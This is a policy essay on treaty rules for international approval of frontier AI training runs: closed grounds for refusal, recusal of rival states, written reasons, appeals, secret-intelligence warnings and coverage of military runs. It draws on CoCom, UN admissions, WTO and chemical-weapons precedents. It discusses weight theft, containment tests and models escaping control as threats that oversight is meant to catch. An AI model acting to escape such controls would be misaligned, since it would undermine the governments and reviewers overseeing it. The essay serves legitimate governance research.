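China could stop the American company Qualcomm from buying the Dutch company NXP because both did business in China. Each had large factories there (SiliconANGLE, 2018), and if they had merged without permission, China could have punished their local subsidiaries or shut them out of its market. The companies abandoned the deal instead, which cost Qualcomm $2 billion.

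A country's regulator can influence a company that earns little there. Ansys made only about 5% of its revenue in China, though Synopsys, which waited for Chinese approval, sold a good deal there. Manus had closed its Chinese operations, so China's influence probably came from its power over the founders, the investors and technology developed in China.

An AI treaty could not count on this kind of pressure. American frontier developers sell little in China, so threatening their sales there would not stop them from training. The international body would rely on inspectors, chip suppliers and State A's own law to enforce its refusal, as described earlier. This has a political advantage, since a country with a huge market would have no more power over the State A firm than a small country with the same vote. But State A would have to enforce a refusal it believed a rival had arranged, and it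 would be much less willing to do so than Qualcomm was to protect its factories.

### Committees in which members could block one another

#### CoCom

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to limit what they sold to communist countries. CoCom operated from 1950 to 1994 and included Japan and nearly all of NATO. A government that wanted an exception for a restricted item needed the consent of every other member.

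European governments and companies complained that the United States used its veto to hold back their sales, particularly of computers, while American firms competed for the same customers. In 1970 and 1971, for example, American officials held up a British sale of ICL computers to a physics institute at Serpukhov, near Moscow, because they feared Soviet scientists would use the machines for weapons research. They agreed to the sale only after Britain accepted safeguards on how the computers were used.

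Nobody can say how many objections in CoCom were commercial, because the committee met in secret and an official protecting an American computer company would have used the same arguments as one worried about Soviet missiles. CoCom still functioned for over 40 years because its members had a common enemy and depended on American protection. The United States also requested many exceptions for its own exporters, so its allies could have retaliated. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and lets each government decide on its own exports.

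#### The Iraq sanctions committee

The members of the UN committee that supervised sanctions on Iraq did not all share the same aims. From December 1996, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq spend its oil revenue on food, medicine and other civilian goods. Any of the committee's 15 members could put a contract on "hold", which stopped the goods until that member was satisfied.

By mid-2002 members had contracts worth more than $5 billion on hold. The United States had placed most of the holds, often because it feared that Iraq would use equipment such as pumps and electrical parts to make weapons. Other members objected that Iraq needed the equipment to repair its water and power systems. In May 2002 the Security Council changed the default so that only items on a published list of possible military goods needed close review.

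The committee was also bad at catching fraud, which its members cared about less. UN staff warned it about suspicious prices in roughly 70 contracts, a possible sign that suppliers were paying kickbacks to the Iraqi government, but it held none of the contracts for that reason. Letting any of fifteen members veto a contract therefore caused long delays for Iraq's civilians and did little to protect the programme from fraud.

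#### The carbon-project board

The strongest statistical evidence of political influence comes from the Executive Board that registered carbon projects under the Kyoto Protocol. Its members were supposed to act as experts, not as representatives of their governments. In *What determines UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects in developing countries?*, Flues, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010) analysed the Board's decisions on projects and on methods for calculating emission cuts. They found that the quality of an application mattered, but that having a member on the Board also improved a country's chances of approval.

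Part of this effect might be innocent, since a country with a member on the Board may learn how to write a better application. The study is also about favouritism towards one's own side, whereas the danger for State A is hostility from the other side. Both would distort an AI council's decisions. If members' own firms got easier approvals, states without a seat would face the strictest reviews even if nobody meant to block them.

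### Obstruction that stops short of refusal

A state that openly blocks a rival invites retaliation, so it has good reason to choose methods that look like ordinary caution.

The simplest way to delay a review is to keep asking questions. Drafters can limit how often a reviewer stops the clock, but a regulator can also get around a deadline by asking the applicant to withdraw and refile. China's commerce ministry asked Qualcomm and NXP to do this in April 2018. They agreed, and moved the end date of their agreement from 25 April to 25 July, according to Qualcomm (2018). The request was technically voluntary, but an applicant that needs a regulator's approval can hardly refuse, and the official record then shows a new application instead of a late decision.

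A rival state can impose excessive conditions on a project and still claim to have approved it. In 2023 SAMR, China's antitrust regulator, reportedly asked several merging companies to offer in China the products they sold elsewhere, which Reuters (2023) described as a way to counter American export controls. A company can't promise this if its own government forbids the sales. In 2020 Nvidia promised to keep supplying China on fair terms so that it could buy the networking company Mellanox. The United States later banned it from selling its best AI chips there, and in December 2024 SAMR began investigating whether Nvidia had broken its promises, according to Caixin's *China Approves Synopsys–Ansys Merger With Eight Conditions Amid Post-Sanctions Rebound* (2025). A regulator reviewing an AI training run could similarly require State A's firm to give foreign customers equal access to its model,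 knowing that State A might prohibit it.

A rival state could also leak information from the dossier, which requires no vote. An official who has read it could tell a newspaper that the State A firm failed a containment test, and leave out that it fixed the fault a week later. Investors and customers might leave the firm before the international body made a decision. A quieter leak to State B's own developers would be more useful, since they would learn how the leading firm trains its models and the firm might never find out.

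Governments can also trade an approval for something unrelated to safety. The philosopher Joy Gordon reported in *Harper's Magazine* in 2002 that the United States released about $80 million of Chinese contracts with Iraq while it was seeking China's support in the Security Council for new sanctions rules, and later released Russian contracts worth hundreds of millions.

For AI, the obvious trade is over chips. China could offer to approve American training runs if the United States relaxed its export controls, and the United States could likewise offer to approve Chinese runs in return for concessions. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that the two countries must not use their AI dialogue for such bargains, because half-hearted safety work done as a concession won't succeed. Sheehan thinks binding agreements between them are probably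 impossible for now. Dual-key approval would need such an agreement, and every application would then give them another chance to bargain.

### When the rival is right

A state can have a selfish reason to refuse a training run and still be right that the run is dangerous. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before American regulators did, during a trade war with the United States. It may have wanted to hurt Boeing, but the aircraft was unsafe. A home regulator may miss risks because it wants its firms to succeed, and foreign rivals have the strongest incentive to find them. State B's engineers might search the State A firm's containment plan for flaws more thoroughly than a neutral expert would.

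Rivals can be useful in this way only if their refusals are some evidence that a run is dangerous. At the illustrative rates used earlier, an independent second reviewer that judges honestly stops nearly 11 acceptable runs for each dangerous one, so about 9% of the runs it refuses are dangerous. If it also blocks half of the remaining runs for political reasons, it stops slightly more dangerous runs, but only about 2% of the runs it refuses are dangerous, and State A would soon stop taking its refusals seriously.

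The motive behind a refusal is therefore a poor test of whether State A should respect it. The court upheld the GE decision because part of the Commission's reasoning was sound, whatever American politicians thought of its motives. Nobody could examine the reasoning behind the Manus order or China's silence on Intel, so even a good reason would have looked like a pretext.

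## Writing rules against politically motivated refusal

A treaty can limit the grounds for refusing a training run, require reasons for a refusal, bar states with an interest in the outcome from voting, and let an independent panel review the decision. It can't stop a council member from wanting a rival's run to fail. States have tried all of these rules in other fields, but have often ignored them when the stakes were high.

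### Closed grounds

> The international body may refuse a training run only on a ground listed in Annex 1. No member may make its vote depend on anything else, including the decision on another application.

The United Nations has a long record with a rule like this. Article 4 of its Charter requires an applicant to be a state, be peace-loving, accept the Charter's obligations, and be able and willing to carry them out. The General Assembly admits new members on the Security Council's recommendation. In 1947 the Soviet Union made its support for Italy and Finland depend on the admission of Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a member could lawfully do this, and in May 1948 the judges answered no by nine votes to six.

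In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the ICJ majority read the text of Article 4 of the UN Charter as fixing the reasons for refusing a state as well as the conditions for admitting it, so a state that meets all five conditions qualifies. If members could add others, their discretion would be almost unlimited and the list would mean little. The Charter binds the Security Council even though it is a political body. A demand that other states be admitted at the same time is a new condition because it has nothing to do with the applicant, and members must judge each application on its own merits.

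The majority also let members consider any factor they could reasonably and in good faith connect with a listed condition, and almost any dispute has some connection with being "peace-loving". The opinion covered only what members said about their votes, since nobody can control the reasons in a voter's mind.

The *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Basdevant, Winiarski, Sir Arnold McNair and Read* (1948) considered the five conditions necessary but not sufficient. The Charter provides that membership "is open" to states that meet them, but does not say that the UN must admit them. Admission is a political act, and the dissenters thought a political body could weigh any political consideration in good faith. They also found it strange to let a member vote on the basis of a reason it was forbidden to mention. Drafters can settle whether the list is exhaustive by writing "only" into the treaty, as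 the clause above does. The second objection is harder to answer, because a closed list may lead members to hide their real reasons.

In December 1948 the Assembly recommended that members follow the Court's opinion, but the Soviet Union did not. It later vetoed the applications of Libya, Japan, Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos in a single week, while again offering to trade votes, according to TIME's *Five More Nyets*. By 1955 most other members had stopped following the opinion too. According to the United Nations yearbook for that year, an Assembly committee rejected Cuba's attempts to mention Article 4 and the opinion in a resolution on 18 pending applications. On 13 December the government in Taiwan, which then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia's application, and the Soviet Union vetoed those of 13 non-communist states. The next day the Soviet Union proposed a list without Mongolia or Japan,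 and the Assembly admitted all 16 states on it that evening. Members had voted on each state separately, so they could say that they had respected Article 4.

The United States did something similar in August 1975, when it vetoed UN membership for both North and South Vietnam because the Security Council had refused to consider South Korea's application. After the United States had cast its vetoes, Tanzania's delegate read out the 1948 opinion (UN Security Council, *1836th Meeting*, 1975).

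Imseis, in *On membership of the United Nations and the State of Palestine*, still credits the opinion with limiting political conditions in the long run. Only five of the 87 successful applications since 1963 met any objection. But that figure leaves out unsuccessful applications, and decolonisation had made it politically harder to oppose new states. The opinion probably helped most where no powerful member cared much about the result.

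An AI treaty should make its grounds for refusal easier to check than the UN Charter's requirement that new members be "peace-loving". Regulators could verify a ground such as "an attack team with an ordinary employee's access copied a test file within 30 days", whereas "the weights are not secure enough" would fit almost any data centre. An unforeseen danger may fit none of the listed grounds, so members need a quick way to add one for future applications.

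### Written reasons

A refusal takes effect when the regulator sends the applicant a written decision. The decision must state the ground for refusal, set out the facts and the evidence for each, and specify what change would remove the objection. Evidence may go into a confidential annex only if publishing it would expose a source, a security measure or a trade secret. The applicant must still receive a summary of that evidence detailed enough to answer.

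This clause would have covered China's silence on the Intel merger. It also makes it harder for regulators to change their excuses, because one that refuses a training run on the grounds of the run's network connection can't later claim that it was worried about pathogens.

The council should vote on a written finding rather than on the run itself. Suppose eight of its 15 members want to stop the State A run after the secretariat has approved it. Three think the weights are insecure, three doubt the containment plan and two think the firm has understated its compute. A vote on the run itself would stop it, even though 12 or 13 members reject each reason. If eight members must agree on the same finding, the run goes ahead. Requiring a shared finding makes it harder for rivals with different excuses to block a run together. It could also let through a run with several moderate weaknesses, so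 the secretariat should be able to propose a finding on their combined effect.

The decision should show how each member voted. When the Security Council's admissions committee failed to agree on Palestine's application in 2011, its report did not identify the members that had objected. Imseis had to work out their positions from a public debate.

Making states explain themselves in public has done little to restrain them. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within 10 working days of any Security Council veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Security Council Report (2026), from an organisation that follows the Council's work, lists 13 vetoed subjects that the Assembly discussed under this rule by the end of 2025. One was Palestine's membership, which the United States vetoed in 2024. The rule doesn't require states that cast a veto to speak,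 but all of them did, and vetoes remained frequent. The explanations give other governments something to criticise, and an AI panel could go further by annulling a refusal whose reasons don't hold up.

Confidential evidence needs its own safeguard. The EU's highest court ruled in 2013 on the case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because the UN listed him as a supporter of terrorism. The court said that authorities could withhold evidence from Kadi for security reasons, but that if they also withheld it from the court, the judges would decide without it. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule and let a lawyer with security clearance challenge the confidential evidence on the firm's behalf. The lawyer couldn't discuss that evidence with the firm, though, and might miss an error that its engineers would notice.

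### Recusal

> The home state and any member on the register of competing states may speak and submit evidence but may not vote. An independent officer publishes their names ten days before the vote. Majorities are calculated as a share of the members entitled to vote.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the state requesting a challenge inspection nor the state to be inspected may vote on it. The request identifies both, which leaves little room to dispute who is excluded, but no state has yet used the procedure.

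Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, which has been tested more fully, requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), only six members have ever done so: Argentina, Britain, Egypt, France, India and Pakistan. India and Pakistan abstained consistently on their own dispute in the early 1950s. The last abstention was Argentina's in June 1960, in a dispute with Israel over the capture of Adolf Eichmann.

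In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have declared the referendum in Crimea invalid. *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) points out that no Council member said Russia had to abstain. In February 2022 Russia also vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. Scholars have since returned to the obligatory abstention rule, including Kato (2025) in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*.

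The wording of Article 27(3) makes it easy to avoid. Members can dispute whether a "dispute" exists, who is a party to it, and whether the decision falls under the right chapter of the Charter. Someone also has to object before the vote, and permanent members rarely want to create a precedent that could bind them later. The draft clause therefore has an officer apply the rule automatically, using a register. A state would go on the register if one of its developers had carried out or applied for a run above 10^26 FLOP in the past two years.

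State A loses little by giving up its council vote, because it already holds the national key. Excluding its competitors changes much more. Suppose four other council members have competing developers:

| Who may not vote | Members left | Votes to stop a run the secretariat approved (majority) | Votes to permit a run it refused (two thirds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 8 | 10 |
| State A | 14 | 8 | 10 |
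| The four competing states | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| State A and the four competing states | 10 | 6 | 7 |

If the four competitors and four other members want to stop the run, they succeed under either of the first two rules. Without the competitors, only four votes against the run remain, and it starts.

The United States and China, which know the most about frontier training, could not vote on each other's runs. The ten remaining members may know very little about it and would depend heavily on the secretariat. Competing states should therefore keep the right to question the firm and submit technical objections, which the secretariat must answer in writing. This preserves the competing states' incentive to find real flaws.

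Both governments may refuse to join a treaty on these terms. One compromise would count a state's vote on a rival's training run only when it votes to approve, since approval goes against its commercial interest. But the two countries could then trade approvals, as UN members did in 1955. If both governments insist on full voting rights, drafters should at least exclude the home state from the vote and put more effort into the rules on reasons and appeals.

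### Treating like runs alike

> The body must treat applications alike if they present similar risks under Annex 1, whatever the applicant's nationality. If it treats them differently, its decision must explain why.

Two tests from trade law are useful here. The first is whether two products are "like", which depends on physical properties, uses, consumers' preferences and customs classification. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization (WTO) Appellate Body held that a product's danger to health is also relevant. The second applies when a government claims an exception, for instance to protect health or natural resources. The government must not apply it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that disguises a restriction on trade.

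A dispute over shrimp shows how the second test works. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. It gave countries around the Caribbean three years to comply and others only four months. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim but found the treatment discriminatory. The United States made its rules more flexible and tried to negotiate with Asian countries, and in 2001 the Appellate Body let the revised ban stand.

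For AI, likeness should depend on risk. Suppose the body refuses the State A run three months after approving one from State C:

| | State A firm | State C firm |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Time an attack team needed to reach a test file | 12 days | 10 days |
| Capacity of the outgoing connection | 10 gigabytes a day | 40 gigabytes a day |
| Detailed pathogen data | None | None |
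| Decision | Refused because someone could steal the weights | Approved on condition that the firm halve its outgoing capacity |

Even after the change, State C's connection could carry two terabytes of weights out in 100 days, compared with 200 for State A's. State A's data centre also held out longer against the attackers. The extra 13% of compute has no obvious bearing on theft. Unless the body can identify another difference that justifies treating the firms differently, it should offer State A's firm a conditional approval too.

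The international body might have a good reason to refuse State A's run three months after approving a similar one from State C. Attack methods could have improved since then, or State A's model might be much more dangerous if stolen. The treaty must let the body learn from experience, because otherwise one careless approval would force it to approve every similar run. If the standard has changed, the body should say so and apply the new standard to State C's next application too.

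Rules that appear neutral also need checking. A limit of 400,000 chips per data centre would be suspect if only State A had a data centre above that size and the body could not justify the number.

### Appeals

The applicant or its home state may appeal to an independent panel within 10 days. The panel must then decide within 30 days whether the refusal rests on a listed ground, follows the required procedure, has adequate evidence, and is consistent with decisions on similar runs. The panel may annul the refusal and return the file, but it may not approve the run.

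The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, is a political body that also decides legal disputes. Its 36 members are states, and the losing side can appeal to the International Court of Justice. In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to the Council. The four states replied that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, and that an aviation body had no authority to judge it.

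The Council decided on 29 June 2018 that it could hear the case. Two years later the ICJ unanimously rejected the appeals and upheld the Council's jurisdiction by 15 votes to one, according to the American Society of International Law. The ICJ (2020) held that a disagreement about aviation is still a disagreement about aviation even if it grew out of a wider dispute. Otherwise a state could escape review by choosing a political defence. The four states had also argued that it would be improper for the Council to rule on such matters. The judges doubted that standards of judicial propriety could easily apply to the Council, and found no threat to the integrity of its work.

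These judgments establish that a political body may decide legal questions, but they don't show that it decides them well. The Council had voted by secret ballot and given no reasons, and the ICJ remarked that reasons would help it with future appeals. The four states reopened their airspace in January 2021 after a political settlement, before the Council had ruled on whether the closure was lawful. The Council first decided a dispute on its merits in May 2025, when it held Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17.

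An AI treaty should assign appeals to people who don't take instructions from governments. The appeals panel could have two lawyers and three experts, with the experts drawn by lot from the list used for deadlocks, excluding anyone who had worked on the case.

How closely the panel examines a refusal matters as much as who sits on the panel. If it decided the whole case afresh, it would take over the international body's power of approval. If it asked only whether the body had some evidence, nearly every refusal would survive, because every dossier has some flaw to cite. WTO panels use a middle standard for food safety measures. They ask whether respectable scientific evidence and coherent reasoning support a government's risk assessment, even if other scientists disagree. An AI panel could use the same standard without having to prove anyone's motives. That would help it avoid what *Dissenting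 Opinion by M. Zoričič*, another of the 1948 dissents, called "the slippery ground of politics".

After the panel annuls a refusal, different officials should make a new decision within 10 days. They could refuse again only on new evidence or a properly supported finding. If the panel annulled a second refusal, the file would go to a new panel of experts with power to decide for the body. The run would still need international approval, but these experts would decide whether to give it, instead of the body's officials.

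#### Remedies after the market has moved on

The first round, including the new decision, takes up to 50 days. That would cost the State A firm up to $1.2 billion in idle chips, or $480 million if other uses recovered 60% of the cost. The firm can't start training during the appeal, because a successful theft would make the panel's answer irrelevant. If a rival releases a comparable model in the meantime, permission to train may be worth much less than on the day of the refusal.

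Courts rarely make up for this kind of loss. The European Commission wrongly blocked Schneider Electric's purchase of Legrand in 2001. Schneider won its appeal within about a year but still had to sell Legrand, and in 2009 the EU's highest court limited its damages to certain costs of the reopened review.

An AI treaty could set up a fund to pay compensation for wrongful refusals. A fee of 1% of each run's computing cost would be $24 million for the State A run. Twenty such applications a year would raise $480 million, enough to cover one wrongful refusal. The fund should be separate from the reviewers' budget so that they don't approve a dangerous run to save money. It should pay only when the evidence plainly couldn't support the refusal, not for every honest mistake.

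Money won't restore a lost lead, so the body should also carry over every finding the panel left intact. The firm could then update its plan, perhaps for newer chips, without another 90-day review.

### A refusal based on secret intelligence

Suppose that on day 80 State B tells the international body that a foreign spy service has recruited an engineer at the State A firm. State B won't reveal how it knows. On day 90 the secretariat refuses the run because someone could steal the weights.

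The refusal passes the first test, since theft is a listed ground. The written decision can mention an insider risk and put State B's report in the annex, but the firm can hardly answer an accusation against someone it can't identify. Recusal doesn't help either, because State B influenced the decision without voting. When State A's lawyers point out that State C's less secure data centre was approved, the secretariat can reply that nobody has reported a spy there.

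The appeal puts more pressure on State B. If State B lets the panel read the underlying material, the panel can judge whether the material supports the claim. If State B withholds the material, the panel must disregard the report and will probably annul the refusal. But State B may be telling the truth and protecting an agent whose life is at risk, and in that case the rule would let a spy keep working on the run.

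The body should therefore treat the report as a lead and independently check the danger. It could pause the decision for 14 days while an attack team with an engineer's access tries to remove a two-terabyte test file. If the team succeeds, the body can refuse the run on evidence that the firm can see and State A can check, whether or not the spy exists. If the team fails, the secretariat should withdraw the refusal unless State B produces more evidence.

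The pause would cost up to $336 million in idle chips, so State B might send a false warning about every application. The treaty should allow only one such pause per application, and the body should record how many of each state's warnings led its testers to a real weakness.

### Hidden motives and real flaws

State B's safest way to block a training run for political reasons is to find a small but real flaw and exaggerate it. It can persuade others to vote for a finding that is accurate and relevant but much less serious than they claim. The panel would annul the most exaggerated findings, but it has to allow for honest reviewers who are more cautious than State A.

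Published votes and findings could reveal a pattern over time. If the body refuses 10% of acceptable runs from other states, it would refuse at least four of State A's first ten by chance only about 1.3% of the time. It would refuse at least two about 26% of the time, so two refusals would prove nothing. State A would also have to show that its ten runs were as safe as the others, and State B's firm might already have caught up by the time it did.

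## Covering training runs carried out by states

The rules on reasons, voting and appeals are written for cases where a company wants to train the model. A government may also train one, directly or through a contractor, which causes two problems. First, State A's regulator would have to review its own government, and officials who refuse a defence minister's project may lose their jobs. Second, if the treaty exempts state-run projects, firms can present their own runs as government work.

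For decades, the US Department of Energy and its predecessors largely regulated their own nuclear weapons plants, which mostly fell outside the licensing system for private reactors. In June 1989 the FBI raided one of these plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Cleaning up the weapons sites will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Congress created an outside safety board in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations.

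In the earlier example, two reviewers together let through 12% of dangerous runs. If State A's regulator approves whatever its government proposes, the international body is the only check left, and 20% get through. Exempting state runs would remove that check too. The State A firm could also exploit the exemption by selling the defence ministry a cheap licence to its model and calling the run a defence contract. It would then skip a 90-day review that might cost it $2.2 billion in idle chips.

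### Where other regimes draw the line

#### State aircraft

The 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international aviation, applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3 treats aircraft used in military, customs and police services as state aircraft, so an aircraft's status depends on its use rather than its owner. State aircraft need special permission to enter another country's airspace. Governments also promise to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft.

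That promise is much weaker than the detailed rules for airlines. In March 2014 a Scandinavian Airlines jet came close to a Russian reconnaissance aircraft that was flying south of Sweden without transmitting its position. Governments have also claimed civil status when it suited them. In the 2000s the CIA moved prisoners through Europe on private companies' aircraft, often as ordinary civil flights, which let it avoid asking for special permission. Anyone drafting an AI treaty with two sets of rules should expect governments to choose between them in the same way.

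#### Nuclear-weapon states and naval reactors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. In 1967 West Germany, Japan and others complained that this would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and President Johnson offered to accept inspections in the United States except at sites with "direct national security significance". All five recognised nuclear-weapon states eventually made voluntary offers of this kind. The IAEA chooses sites from a list that each government supplies. The American list has included more than 200 facilities, but the agency inspects only a few, because it has little money and the inspections can't show whether a country that already has bombs is making more.

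The voluntary offers answered the commercial complaint better than the political one. India still calls the treaty discriminatory.

States without nuclear weapons have an exception too. Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, a government may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine. It must tell the agency the amount and composition of the material, but the agency has no power to approve the military use or to ask for classified details. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

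No country appears to have used the exception yet, but it has already weakened confidence in the inspections. Australia, which plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines from the United States, may be the first to use it. American submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and one reactor core contains enough for several bombs. Australia has promised to accept sealed reactors and not to enrich uranium, but China objects that the arrangement would set a precedent. Brazil is building its own nuclear-powered submarine, and Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to develop naval reactors.

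#### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies first to governments. Each member had to declare its own stockpiles and weapons factories, open them to inspectors and destroy them. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. A treaty that covered only private chemical companies would have missed nearly all of these weapons.

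The Convention allows some defensive work. A member may hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes such as testing gas masks, and may produce them for protection mainly at a single small facility, which inspectors visit. Under rules called managed access, the host of a challenge inspection may cover equipment, log off computers and put away sensitive papers, but must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

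The Chemical Weapons Convention's full coverage of state programmes has not stopped secret ones. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed the Russian state. The United States also partly exempted itself through domestic law. The Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the Convention in 1997, and a 1998 act lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

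#### The EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so a private contractor gets the same exclusion as an army. A recital explains that a military system comes under the Act if someone uses it for civilian or police work, even temporarily, and that a system sold for both kinds of use falls under the Act from the start.

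It is too early to measure the harm this exclusion has done. Its obvious weakness is that the Act doesn't define national security, so a government could apply the term to surveillance that would otherwise count as policing. An exclusion based on use also works better for a finished product than for a training run, because a general-purpose model has no exclusive use when its training begins.

### Government projects in late 2026

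No government appears to have announced a frontier training run of its own, but the United States is building much of what it would need for one. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, in November 2025. It connects the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. The department's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, promises a way to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, up to a trillion, and computing for open, restricted and classified work.

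A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that comes to

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is enough to require a review under the thresholds suggested earlier. A "sparse" model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token would need only a tenth as much.

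The department may soon have enough chips for a larger run. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn 2026), a set of slides, gives the combined speed of its supercomputers as more than 4 zettaFLOP/s (4 × 10^21 operations per second) at low precision. At the 16-bit precision assumed for the State A firm's chips, their speed might be an eighth of that, about the same as the whole State A cluster's. But the machines are in several places and are needed for other work, and the total may include some that are not yet running. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes two of the new supercomputers, Equinox and Solstice, as planned systems.

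Most Genesis projects are much smaller. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 awards worth $159 million, for work such as simulating a fusion device and designing enzymes. An average award of about $13 million would buy a little under 10^25 FLOP if it were all spent on computing at $2 per chip-hour.

The Department of Energy is developing its first open-weight model, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee, a private laboratory. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing to the programme. A model trained for a national laboratory on computing time donated by a company could plausibly count as either public or private.

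The Pentagon mostly buys finished models, and it has agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks. In March 2026, however, The Decoder relayed a report that officials were discussing secure sites where companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had begun to use "military-tuned" frontier models by September.

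A military version of a model can differ from the civilian one in ways that matter to a reviewer. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents showing that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A reviewer who approves a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks learns little about a version trained to help with them. Outsiders may also learn little about military versions. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want the Pentagon's renamed AI office to publish more, as its predecessor did.

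State projects are harder to identify in China. Public money supports the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which have all trained large language models. China Telecom, a state-owned company, announced a trillion-parameter model in 2024. But private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have built most of the leading Chinese models. Also in 2024, Chinese military researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on an open model from Meta.

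Public institutions elsewhere have trained smaller models. By the same rule of thumb, Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B (2023) took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Switzerland's Apertus (2025) about 6.3 × 10^24.

A treaty that covered only companies would reach most frontier training today, but that could change quickly. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that large secret state-run facilities probably didn't exist, but warned that governments might build them as they realized how advanced AI could increase their power.

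### Whether to exempt military runs

Governments have three serious reasons to want an exemption for their own training runs. The first is secrecy, since State A's rivals could learn from even a short application when its next military model was due and roughly how large it would be. The second is deterrence. A rival may hesitate to attack if it doesn't know how good State A's cyber defences are, and State A will not want to wait for foreign approval to improve them. A temporary suspension of the rules could cover the most urgent cases. The third is ratification. An American treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present, and the conditions the Senate attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention suggest that many senators would oppose foreign control over military AI.

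A military model is at least as dangerous as a civilian one if someone steals it or it escapes control, and it may be more dangerous if it was trained to attack computer networks. Exempting state training runs would also benefit members unequally. A government that owns many of its country's laboratories could exempt far more runs than one that relies on private firms, and the second government would have an incentive to take over some of its firms' projects.

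An exemption would also weaken verification. An undeclared site with 100,000 chips would otherwise be a violation, but State A could say that the site is military and refuse to discuss it, so finding the site would not prove a violation.

A full exemption for state training runs could eventually leave the treaty with nothing to cover. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies move frontier training into a joint public-private project with strong security, and eventually merge the remaining projects into it. If that happened, every allied frontier run would be part of a state-run project and therefore exempt.

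The training rules in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement contain no general exemption for governments. Each member promises not to conduct training runs above the limit and to prohibit others from doing so. Scher and colleagues still list secret state-backed projects inside member countries among the main ways the agreement could fail.

### Five rules tested on a shared cluster

Suppose a civilian laboratory in State A has 100,000 chips like the State A firm's. For 100 days it uses 40,000 of them to train its own science model and 60,000 to train a model that the defence ministry wants for finding flaws in foreign military software. The defence run uses about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

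| Rule | What happens to the defence run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | Both reviewers examine the whole dossier | State A may refuse to join or may hide the run |
| Coverage with restricted inspection | Both must approve, but the international team can't see classified data | The team can't fully judge misuse |
| Self-certification with a compute declaration | The ministry certifies the run and inspectors check its size | Nobody abroad can refuse it |
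| Exemption below 10^26 FLOP | It is over the ceiling and needs both approvals | The ministry could split it into three smaller runs |
| Exemption until release or transfer | It needs no approval until someone else receives the model | A thief could take the model first |

In theory, the safest rule would cover every training run carried out by a state. Drafters could protect some secrets by using cleared staff and reading rooms, as they would for a private developer's dossier, but few defence ministries would let a rival's experts study a cyber weapon under any conditions.

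Self-certification works better on a shared cluster than at a purely military site, because inspectors can check the ministry's declaration against civilian records. The 100,000 chips provide 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. Inspectors already monitor the science run, which uses 96 million, so the ministry has to account for the other 144 million. If it declares only 100 million, the inspectors know that 44 million are missing. But even an accurate declaration gives the international body no power to stop the run, so this rule amounts to notification.

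A ceiling should count all the compute that went into a model, including the civilian part. If it counted only the ministry's own computation, the ministry could take an approved model of 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP and add 9 × 10^25 FLOP of military training without a review. Counting all the compute would make many of the military versions that the Pentagon wants subject to review, and governments would resist that.

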